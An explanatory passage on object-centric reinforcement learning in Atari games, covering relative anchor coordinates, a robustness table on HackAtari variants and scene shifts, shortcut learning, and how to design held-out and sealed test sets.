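An object list usually gives positions in screen coordinates. In *Asterix*, where the player collects objects such as cauldrons, a cauldron five units to the player's right has different coordinates on every platform, and the agent has to learn the same response for each. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, instead subtract the position and velocity of a chosen object, the anchor, from those of every object. In Atari games the anchor is usually the player's character. If the whole scene shifts by *b*, the shift cancels out:

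(*x*_object + *b*) − (*x*_anchor + *b*) = *x*_object − *x*_anchor.

This breaks any link between an object's place on the screen and the right action. Agents were trained on 13 Atari games with five seeds each, using either a plain network or a transformer, which can process the objects in any order. The last two columns of the next table give the share of performance lost on HackAtari variants and the share lost when the scene shifted, each tested on ten of the games.

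| Agent | Human-normalized score | Loss on HackAtari variants | Loss when the scene shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |
| Plain network, screen coordinates | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
| Plain network, relative coordinates | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, screen coordinates | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, relative coordinates | 1.10 | 4% | about 1% |

The last column provides little evidence about what the agents with relative coordinates learned. Their input is identical before and after the shift, so the small losses are due to chance. The HackAtari column does test what they learned, and relative coordinates clearly helped both kinds of network there. But the ordinary image-based agent also lost only 7%, although such agents collapsed on many variants in the earlier studies.

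The loss may be only 4% partly because of the choice of games and variants. Another reason is the averaging, since an interquartile mean would hardly show a collapse confined to two of the ten games. The small loss therefore doesn't mean that the agent is free of shortcuts. In Pong, for example, the opponent's height relative to the player still matches the ball's, so an agent could follow the opponent as before.

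Changing the order of the object list cut the plain networks' performance by 85% to 93% with either kind of coordinates, because they had learned to identify each object by its place in the list. The transformers were unaffected.

The anchor has to be an object that matters to the task. In a custom game of tag, the transformer made 1.8 catches per episode using ordinary coordinates. It made 22.4 with the player as anchor and 20.7 with the target, but only 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with a distractor. Derstroff and colleagues chose the anchors by hand and assumed perfect object detection.

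### When variants become training levels

Agents can learn most published variants, including Pong with the frozen opponent, if they train on them. A developer could therefore add every known variant to the training set and report excellent robustness, but those scores would only measure performance on training levels.

In the invented level with the gate, an agent trained on both the standard and late openings can still rely on counting steps. The openings overlap during steps 45 to 49, so the agent can pass the test designed to catch step-counters by walking through at step 47 without checking whether the gate is open. Opening the gate at steps 60 to 69 instead would expose the shortcut.

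Overfitting can also come from the agent's design. An agent given binary masks is bound to pass a test that changes colours, and an agent given relative coordinates is bound to pass one that shifts the scene. Insensitivity to these changes is useful, but passing the tests doesn't predict how the agent will handle changes its designers didn't plan for. HackAtari's variants have been public since 2024, and some of the researchers who built them also developed the masks and the relative coordinates.

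Delfosse and colleagues keep training and testing separate by training only on unmodified games. That rule can't apply when the remedy is to vary the training levels. The alternative is to hold out a whole kind of variation. For example, an agent might train with changing colours and speeds, then be tested against opponents that behave differently. Holding out a single car colour would be a much weaker test, because the agent could pass by interpolating between colours it knows.

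A fuller version holds out each kind of variation in turn. With four kinds, the experimenter trains four groups of agents, each without one of the kinds. Ten seeds per group make 40 agents, which take about 21 hours to train on one graphics processor at JAXtari's average of 32 minutes per agent. It is difficult to decide what counts as a separate kind. For example, freezing the opponent in Pong changes its behaviour but also produces unfamiliar images, so training with visual changes might help agents handle it. The experimenter also can't hold out kinds of change that nobody has thought of.

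Sealed test sets guard against deliberate and accidental tuning. An outside group keeps the variants secret, runs the submitted agents and returns only their scores. Developers can still learn something from the scores if they can submit repeatedly. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good agents whose measured scores each have a standard error of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be about 9 points above that agent's true level by luck alone. Organisers can limit submissions, or choose the winner on one sealed set and report its score on another.

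Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a variant removed points that the agent used to earn, hid information it needed or lacked a suitable control. Publishing the variants after the results allows that check, but the organisers then need new ones for the next round.
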